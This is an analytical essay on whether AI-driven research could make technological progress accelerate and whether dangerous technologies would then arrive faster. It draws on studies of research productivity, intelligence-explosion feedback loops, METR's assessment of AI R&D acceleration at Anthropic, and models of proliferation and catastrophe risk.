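The table compares the formula's results with modern estimates, in billions.

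| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The forecast looked very good for a generation. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that it was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population did not fall behind the curve until about 1993. Yet the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, only a few years after the paper came out, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that United Nations demographers expect population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

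Researchers marked the predicted doomsday with a conference in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). Von Foerster had chosen 13 November because it was his birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster expected people to find ways of regulating their own numbers.

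Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes a plausible mechanism behind the curve, a loop in which more people produce more technology, which then supports more people. The loop broke when richer and better-educated parents chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more inventors. The curve's good fit over 2,000 years did not show that this would happen, because it covered only the period when the loop still worked.

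The hyperbola also fit the 2,000 years less well than it seemed to. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the pattern with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, and then its growth gradually sped up. It entered a hyperbolic phase only around 1700, as he explains in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*. This weakens the case for a single law of technological acceleration, which Grinin and colleagues support with von Foerster's curve. They also report a correlation of 0.93 between world population and their own figures for the speed of progress, but both series rise steeply for most of history and would correlate anyway.

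### More researchers for the same growth

If larger populations once made progress faster, the number of researchers should matter even more. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures how much each researcher contributes. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. To allow for differences in pay and equipment, it estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

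Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a roughly constant growth rate. By 2014, keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, therefore fell by nearly 7 percent a year, which halves it about every ten years.

These figures also give an estimate of the returns to research, meaning the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Over the 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. If cumulative effort grew at the same pace, performance doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative effort. Chip research was therefore a very good investment even though research productivity fell sharply.

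In the formula k × A^φ, with k now proportional to the number of researchers, φ is about 0.8 for chips. This feedback is positive, but too weak to keep the doubling time constant unless the number of researchers grows. By the same formula, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight by 2014, and chips would have improved about a thousandfold over that period instead of three-million-fold.

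Bloom and his co-authors also found that research productivity has fallen in medicine and in efforts to raise crop yields. For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has not sped up, and research productivity has halved about every 13 years. This evidence suggests that a growing research workforce kept progress steady. Once the population stops growing, that workforce can't keep doubling every 13 years unless other countries supply researchers or machines do the research.

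The measure has weaknesses. Chip companies also spent money on making chips faster, more reliable and less power-hungry, and a transistor count leaves out those improvements. Research may also move from old products to new ones, so that progress slows in each line of work but continues overall. Bloom's group checked for this in company-level data and still found research productivity falling in most companies.

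*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang and colleagues, is a more direct challenge. It linked patents to records of US firms over 46 years to separate two steps that the earlier study had combined, from researchers to ideas and from ideas to growth. Patents per researcher rose, and there was little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The link between a firm's patents and its growth also stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting fell.

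This distinction matters for the argument about threats because a dangerous invention needs an idea but not a rise in national output. If Fort and her colleagues are right, invention may have sped up without showing in the growth statistics. The weak point in their evidence is that patents may not measure invention well. Korotayev complained to IQ.HSE that many patents are trash and that the number of truly important ones has fallen since the 1950s and 1960s, though he gave no figures. Firms that learn to file three patents where they once filed one will also appear to have more productive researchers. Fort's group checked patent quality, which answers part of this objection, but no measure of quality can reliably show how much an invention changed the world.

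### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure that kind of change in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index treats a paper as disruptive if later researchers cite it but not the older work it built on, since it has made that work less relevant, and as consolidating if they cite both. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA counts as disruptive because biologists stopped citing earlier models that turned out to be wrong.

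Suppose 100 later papers cite a given paper, its sources or both. If 60 cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the sources, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. It can range from −1 to 1. The average index for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell by about 79 to 92 percent between 1980 and 2010.

Holst, Algaba, Tori and colleagues replied in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data had produced the decline. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing its sources, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records. If every properly recorded paper scored 0, and references were missing for 10 papers in 100 in one decade and 1 in 100 in a later one, the average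 would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 without any change in science.

In 2025 Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remained after they excluded papers without references, and that their critics' data had far more of these papers than their own. But other researchers have pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the index for reasons that have little to do with discovery. The average has probably fallen, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

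Even the original figures are less reassuring about threats than the fall in average disruptiveness suggests. Park's group found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year had stayed roughly constant, and that the average fell because less disruptive work multiplied. If threat-creating technologies come mostly from highly disruptive work, a world that publishes ten times as much may produce about as many of them a year as before. In that case, the proportionality assumption would fail.

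### Fast technologies and slow ones

Any figure for technology as a whole also averages over fields that improve at very different speeds. In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted almost all US patents into 1,757 technologies and predicted how fast the performance of each improves. The predicted rates range from about 2 percent a year for mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles to more than 200 percent for a kind of software for managing computer networks. More than 80 percent of the technologies have predicted rates under 25 percent a year, well below the pace of chips.

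These rates are predictions, because direct records of performance exist for only a few dozen technologies. Among those, technologies whose patents were central in the citation network improved faster, and Singh, Triulzi and Magee used that relationship to estimate rates for the rest. The relationship fits the idea that a field gains from its connections to others. But the method gives each technology a single fixed rate, so it can't show whether slow fields have sped up as fast ones advanced.

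The wide gap between fields' rates of improvement is evidence that computing has only a weak effect on the slower ones. In the model that Pichler and colleagues tested on patents, links between two fields bring their growth rates closer together. If computing strongly affected every field, the rates should not range from 2 percent to more than 200 percent. Cheap sensors and better software have surely improved some slow technologies, but most still depend on materials, machinery or living things that people can't improve as quickly as code.

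Technologies that improve slowly can also hold back the products that use them. A device might start with half its cost in electronics and half in its metal casing. If the electronics get 30 percent cheaper every year and the casing 3 percent, the device gets 16.5 percent cheaper in the first year. After ten years the casing makes up 96 percent of the remaining cost, and the device gets only about 4 percent cheaper a year, even though each part is still getting cheaper at its original rate. In the same way, a difficult manufacturing process could hold up a weapon that also needs software, however fast the software improves.

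## Could AI make progress accelerate across many fields?

Better technology once supported more people, who invented more technology, but this loop ended when birth rates fell. AI could restore it, because a company could use the gains from better technology to run more AI systems that do research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this comparison and argues that growth would again get faster and faster. That conclusion holds only if the AI systems improve more quickly than their research gets harder.

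### When the loop can sustain itself

In a standard model, the percentage growth rate of AI capability, A, is proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Since the returns to research equal λ/β, this means that doubling the cumulative research effort must more than double performance.

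Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. If β is 1.25 instead, each takes about 19 percent longer. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take just under six years in the first case and nearly 25 years in the second. Yet the returns to research differ only modestly, at 1.25 and 0.8, so we can't tell from a rough estimate which case we are in.

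Both cases involve positive feedback, but only the first produces self-sustaining acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the photocopier as an example of a feedback loop that dies out. Xerox launched the first successful plain-paper copier in 1959, and its engineers could then copy documents while designing the next one. This surely saved them some time, but copiers did not improve explosively as a result.

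### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. It measures their output in effective compute, which counts doubling software efficiency the same as doubling computing power.

| Loop | Work AI takes over | Main delay | Returns to research | Chance it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
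|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | About 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Designing better chips and the machines that make them | Many months to refit factories and print chips | About 5 in the past, lower for thinking alone | 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | At least 1 | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

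The evidence for the software loop is the least decisive. Past estimates for several kinds of software range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Thomas Houlden got the figure of 1.2 after adjusting for other kinds of AI progress. Both the fizzling and the accelerating case are well within their range, which is why Forethought gives even odds.

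The figure for chips is more comfortably above 1, and it agrees with the five doublings implied by Bloom et al.'s data. But chip companies achieved this by spending more on laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. AI would at first add only thinking, so the returns would be lower, though Forethought still considers them likely to exceed 1.

The argument about chip production depends little on historical data. If robots can do every job involved in making robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns above 1. Scarce minerals could lower the returns, although past shortages have usually led people to find substitutes or better ways of mining. But no such robots exist, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI, so this loop is the furthest from starting even though it is the most likely to accelerate.

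Forethought puts the odds higher if the loops work together, at 75 percent for software and chip technology and 90 percent for all three. These estimates are the judgments of three researchers and don't account for anything people might do to slow the process, such as regulation.

The delays affect how suddenly an acceleration could come. A software loop could finish within months on existing chips. If it stalled after, say, a thousand-fold improvement, further progress would depend on hardware and might take years to pick up again. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten.

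The room for improvement is even harder to estimate. Forethought guesses that a person learns with about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime. If the first AI to match the best humans needs 10^29 calculations to learn, software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. The other factor of ten million is a guess about how far software could surpass the brain.

There is also a financial loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But outside investors, rather than customers, have paid for most of the expansion. So far the loop has depended on expected profits, and it could stall if investors stopped expecting them.

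### How a century could fit into a decade

Even a very strong AI feedback loop would only make AI better. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated what might happen if the resulting AI systems did research in every field. They defined a century of progress as what the world would achieve in a hundred years at its recent pace, and asked how much research effort it would take to make that much progress in ten years.

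They took λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology as a whole, following Bloom and his co-authors. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, so the model gives steady growth of 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 percent a year, in productivity, which is what an economy can produce from the same labour and equipment. Over a century, this multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

To do this in a decade, technology must advance ten times as fast. Because additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the initial jump in speed takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the research effort. Ideas would then become harder to find at ten times the previous rate, so effort must keep growing by 40 percent a year instead of 4, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years. If effort grows smoothly, without the initial jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it must roughly double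 every year, an increase of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

They think AI could easily supply that much. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. In their conservative case both trends slow, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

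By the same figures, technology as a whole has returns to research of 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, which is far too low for it to sustain its own acceleration. The extra speed would come from the growing number of AI researchers, and other fields would slow down again once that number stopped growing.

The ten years start only when AI systems do as much research as all human scientists together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner. Their case relies mainly on rising test scores and growing computing power. They admit that the tests consist of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while real researchers must choose what to work on and often wait days for a result. I would put less weight on the 300 years than on the more modest point that research effort could grow far faster than it ever has if AI ever matches human scientists' total output.

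The century of progress would also be an average across very different fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could move fastest, because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics would lag, because they need slow or expensive experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the world could make a century of progress even if medicine did not advance at all.

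They illustrate this speed by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would shrink to about eight months, but people would not think or negotiate any faster.

### The part of research that takes time

Suppose a fifth of the time in a research project goes on steps that nobody can shorten, such as growing cells or waiting to see whether patients recover. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 28 percent, of the original time, so it goes 3.6 times as fast. Making everything else a hundred times as fast raises the overall speed-up only to 4.8 times. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project can go at most five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up of the whole project is possible only if the fixed steps take less than a tenth of the original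 time.

AI research has its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers would soon run out of computers to test their ideas on. Some improvements also have a limit that is quickly reached. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. An AI good at this kind of work might cause a burst of progress that ends when the easy gains run out.

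Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss estimated that the efficiency of AI training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If that difference is inherent, a software loop would slow whenever growth in the supply of chips slowed. But the difference may exist only because companies were building ever-larger systems and looked for methods that suited them.

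One reply to these objections is that the fivefold limit applies to a chain of projects in which each waits for the last. A laboratory with enough staff and equipment could run many projects at once and make more discoveries a year without finishing any single project sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI systems could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the best experiments. For AI research itself, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) identifies possible ways around the limits set by training time and the cost of experiments. For example, developers can improve a finished model in days or weeks without training a new one from scratch.

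MacAskill and Moorhouse also did a calculation that included physical work and equipment, which they assumed account for 30 percent of research effort, with thinking accounting for the other 70 percent. Without extra equipment, the initial tenfold jump in speed would then take 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. AI could probably supply that too. But the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, and the objection is that it can't.

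MacAskill and Moorhouse give a less favourable version in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. If extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for experiments, progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying effort by ten million would then speed up progress about 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on these assumptions the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear.

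So the disagreement is mostly about how far thinking can replace experiments, and there is little evidence either way. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure this inside AI companies.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues expressed the feedback condition in terms that AI companies can measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into a single score. On past trends, AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, so they set the returns to research at about 1. A threefold gain in efficiency raises the ECI by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must lead research effort to triple, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

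Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9 percent. Models from the AI company Anthropic gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff using another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. The researchers think the staff very likely overestimated their gain.

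This suggests only that the loop was not yet strong enough on average over that period. A point gained in 2026 was probably worth more than one gained in early 2025, when a well-known trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

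Anthropic's test is whether AI has let it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI.

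The newest evidence comes much closer to a doubling. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

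All of these numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

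People have drawn very different conclusions from the same report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

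That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, with each speed-up causing the next. The scores don't yet show this. According to 80,000 Hours, the line through them became about twice as steep around October 2025. Coding tools may have given Anthropic one large boost, after which progress continued at a steady, faster rate. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the line would keep getting steeper, but one year of data is too little to distinguish the two. METR found that AI's contribution grew over the year, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks in the year ahead. But METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

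### Why the companies' own figures are higher

AI companies publish much larger figures for AI's contribution to their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 had AI agents write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by mid-2026 Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company introduced its coding agent, and that each person produced eight times as much code as before.

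OpenAI's figures have risen even more steeply. The company's median researcher spent almost nothing on AI coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). He guessed that the rise after July came from early access to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they get results. An AI that writes 80 percent of the code may be writing the easiest 80 percent, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries.

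Anthropic staff using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company's models improved only 1.9 times as fast. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that we should expect such a gap, because AI speeds up research work without supplying more chips or data.

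If the twelvefold figure were accurate, the gap would mean that AI had sped up only about half of the process. Staff may also be overestimating the speedup, as people often do when they compare their work with a situation they haven't experienced. The best internal models finished training only between July and October, so most of their effect may not have shown up in the scores yet.

If that last explanation is correct, the loop may be stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Going from six times as productive to twelve is a doubling, which by their formula passes the 15 percent mark if ECI rose by less than about 4.5 points. But staff were rating their own work, which is only one part of research effort, so the true increase would be smaller.

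### Faster AI without faster science

Everything measured so far concerns AI research, which may be unusually easy to speed up. A computer can check within minutes or hours whether a program runs faster, and AI companies already own the computers and the data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that other work requires. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate for years without much effect elsewhere. AI might then solve old mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields changed slowly.

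A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. An AI searching for better test scores might discover, for example, how to learn a new task from far fewer examples, which would be useful in almost any laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but they expect narrow abilities to accelerate first. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that showed little sign of acceleration outside AI companies. Nine out of ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

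## Why would new threats arrive in proportion to the speed of progress?

According to the third link of the argument, if AI speeds up research in general, dangerous technologies will arrive faster by the same factor. People who write about this link usually assume it. RAND's *Speed and Security*, which looks ahead to 2040, hypothesizes that faster change will introduce new security threats. It draws on a literature review and three group discussions rather than a count of threats.

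The simplest model is Bostrom's urn of inventions. Suppose inventors produce v new technologies a year and a fixed share p of them create threats. New threats then arrive at an average rate of p × v a year, and the chance of at least one within T years is 1 − e^(−pvT). In the earlier example, with ten inventions a year and one in a thousand dangerous, the chance over 50 years is 39 percent, and doubling the speed raises it to 63 percent. The average number of threats over the 50 years doubles from 0.5 to 1, so it is proportional to speed, but the chance of seeing at least one is not. A threat in this model need not destroy anything. Nuclear weapons count as one, although civilization has lived with them for about 80 years.

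The model assumes that p stays constant, that each invention is independent of the others, that nobody chooses what to invent, and that a threat begins on the day of its invention. None of these assumptions is quite true, but they don't all bias the model's predictions in the same direction.

### Does the dangerous share stay the same?

The share of new technologies that create threats can change because some fields speed up more than others. Suppose ten new technologies appear each year. One comes from biology, where one in 200 creates a threat, and nine come from other fields, where one in 1,800 does. Biology then supplies half of all threats. If only biology doubles its output, the number of new technologies rises by 10 percent and the number of threats rises by 50 percent, which is much more than proportional. If all the other fields double their output and biology doesn't, the number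 of technologies rises by 90 percent and the number of threats again rises by 50 percent, which is less than proportional.

It isn't clear which of these an AI-driven acceleration would resemble. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most. Advances in biology might lead to new ways to kill people, which advances in mathematics rarely do.

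The share could also fall because later inventions repeat old dangers. A slightly better missile is a new technology but not a new kind of threat. The same thing happens with words in a book, where new ones keep appearing but less and less often. This pattern is called Heaps' law, and *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) gives it as

D ∝ t^γ

where D is the number of different kinds seen after t draws from the urn, and γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 1, new kinds appear in proportion to draws. If γ is ½, drawing twice as fast produces only 1.41 times as many kinds by a given date.

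*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) explains the pattern with an urn whose contents grow. After each draw, the ball goes back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, because people repeat what is familiar. If the colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls, each in a different new colour, also go in, because each novelty makes others possible. As long as ν is smaller than ρ, the exponent γ equals ν/ρ. For example, if each draw adds four extra copies and each novelty adds three new colours, ρ is 4, ν is 2 and γ is ½. If ν is larger than ρ, new colours appear in proportion to the number of draws.

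This model therefore allows proportionality, but only as an upper limit. Nobody has measured γ for dangerous technologies. Researchers tested the urn on records such as texts and music listening, where a novelty may be only a song that someone hasn't played before. Threats would still accelerate even with a γ of ½. If the total number of inventions doubled every ten years, the number of kinds of threat would double every 20.

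### Inventions that come in clusters

If inventions were independent, they would arrive at random. Economists have tested this on lists of basic innovations, the major inventions that can open up new industries. *Breaking the waves* applied several definitions of clustering to one such list and found support only for the weakest, which is that the number of innovations varies more from year to year than chance would produce at a constant rate. de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976. The data cover only three and a half of the 61-year cycles, so the estimate of that cycle's length is unreliable. But both studies suggest that innovations don't arrive at a constant random rate.

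Clustering doesn't by itself change the average number of threats. Suppose threats always come in pairs, but the pairs come half as often as single threats would. The average over 50 years is still 0.5, so arrivals remain in proportion to the speed of progress. The chance of at least one threat falls from 39 to 22 percent, but whenever threats did arrive, governments would have to deal with two at once.

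Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, distinguishes clusters in which one radical innovation sets off a swarm of imitations and improvements from clusters of unrelated innovations that happen to arrive close together. If each new threat sets off an average of 0.5 others, there will be twice as many threats in total as there would be if none set off others. But this is true at any speed, so doubling the speed still only doubles the number of threats. The number rises more than proportionally only if faster progress makes threats more likely to set off others.

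New threats could arrive in proportion to the speed of progress if they come from combining fields. Experts warned of such threats in the World Economic Forum's *The dark side of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2015). Twice as many technologies offer about four times as many pairs to combine, but Weitzman's limit on how many combinations can be tested applies to weapons as much as to useful products.

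### Inventors choose what to look for

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, people draw discoveries and inventions without looking. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission unexpectedly in 1938, but the atomic bomb came from a huge programme to build one.

If most threats come from deliberate programmes, the rate at which they arrive would rise much less than the speed of progress. Suppose a government starts a new weapons programme every 20 years and each takes ten years to succeed. If technology advances twice as fast, each programme might take only five years. The next weapon would then arrive five years sooner, but after that weapons would still arrive only once every 20 years. The rate would rise more if faster progress also led governments to start more programmes, as it might in an arms race.

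Choice matters in ordinary research too. In the economic model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms look for useful combinations of ideas, and their rate of success depends on how far apart those ideas are. It also depends on crowding among firms, whose strength the model calls the congestion elasticity. If this elasticity is ½, twice as many firms pursuing equally distant ideas make only 1.41 times as many discoveries. Doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, may therefore bring much less than twice as many threats even if p is constant, because v doesn't double.

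One argument for ignoring choice is Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the helicopter, which Leonardo da Vinci imagined as a flying machine with a rotating screw several centuries before anyone could build one. If the conjecture is true, people's choices affect when each ball leaves the urn but not whether it does. That supports the urn as a picture of the very long run. But the proportionality assumption is about the number of threats per year, which depends on timing, and the conjecture leaves timing open.

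Bans can also keep the arrival of new threats from rising in full proportion to progress, at least for a while. Sandberg found that they work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides. They tend to fail for what he calls "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption but could do little about code that anyone could copy. Bans are therefore likely to increase the share of threats that are cheap and easy to spread.

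### When an old threat becomes cheap

The arrival model counts each threat once, when somebody invents it. But a weapon that thousands of groups can build is more dangerous than the same weapon in the hands of one government, and it can spread that far without anyone inventing a new threat.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how this might happen with nuclear weapons, which nine states now have. 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools can make parts that once required conspicuous factories. Simulation can replace some tests that other countries might notice. Language models may supply tacit knowledge, the know-how that specialists learn from experience and seldom write down. AI companies can contribute to this without intending to, because they train models to be good at science and mathematics in general, which sells,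 and some of that ability carries over to weapons.

The political scientist Montgomery, cited by Allison and Herzog, is less worried and argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states already have skilled users, whom they compare to the drone racers who became the core of Ukraine's military drone operations. The comparison is weak, because flying a racing drone is much closer to flying a military one than using a chatbot is to working with uranium. Better advice from AI would also lower only one of the barriers, because a state would still have to make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, which usually takes large plants or leaves traces that inspectors can detect.

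Where access does spread, the danger can grow far more than in proportion to the speed of progress. Suppose the number of groups able to build some weapon doubles every four years. After 20 years, 32 times as many groups can build it. If technology advances twice as fast and the number doubles every two years, 1,024 times as many can, so doubling the speed squares the growth in access. This effect takes time, however, and a burst of invention adds little immediate danger if the new weapon stays expensive for decades.

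*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses two numbers to model the danger from access to destructive technology. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. When P is small, the hazard rate is E × P, and civilization has an even chance of surviving for about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos put E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and thought a few advances in biotechnology could raise it to 10,000. If P were then one in ten million, civilization would have a 1 percent chance of ending within ten years and a 50 percent chance of ending within about 700.

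To see how many people might gain this ability, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques. Between 2008 and 2015 there were more than 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. This is a very generous estimate of E, which he defined to include only people who could both make the weapon and deliver it in sufficient quantity. He acknowledged that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish such papers. Nobody has data on P either. His model is more useful for showing how strongly the risk depends on access than for estimating the risk itself.

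### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, objected that Sotos's main model keeps the number of dangerous agents constant even though technology keeps getting cheaper. They built their own model in steps and concluded that the risk would go from negligible to overwhelming within a single "dangerous decade", which might start in the 2020s. Their paper is an unfinished draft that was later put online. According to the accompanying note, work on it stopped in 2018, though the note's author still believes that cumulative risk will grow faster than exponentially.

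They start, as Sotos did, with a fixed number of agents, n, each of which has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. (Here p is a chance per agent, not the share of technologies that are dangerous.) The probability of a catastrophe within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

With 100 agents and a p of 0.00001, it reaches 10 percent after about a hundred years and 95 percent only after 3,000.

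Next they let the number of agents grow exponentially as equipment gets cheaper. To support this, they calculate from the distribution of wealth in the United States that halving the price of a device lets about three times as many people buy it. But the figure they use describes the richest part of the population, so it can't apply once most people can afford the device. Buyers also have to know how to use the device.

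Their headline case starts with one agent, the number of agents grows as e^(0.5t), where t is the time in years, and p is 0.00001. They calculate a 99 percent probability of catastrophe by year 20 by multiplying the number of agents in that year, about 22,000, by the 20 years that have passed. The result, about 440,000 agent-years of exposure, is too high because it treats all 22,000 agents as if they had been there from the beginning, when there was only one.

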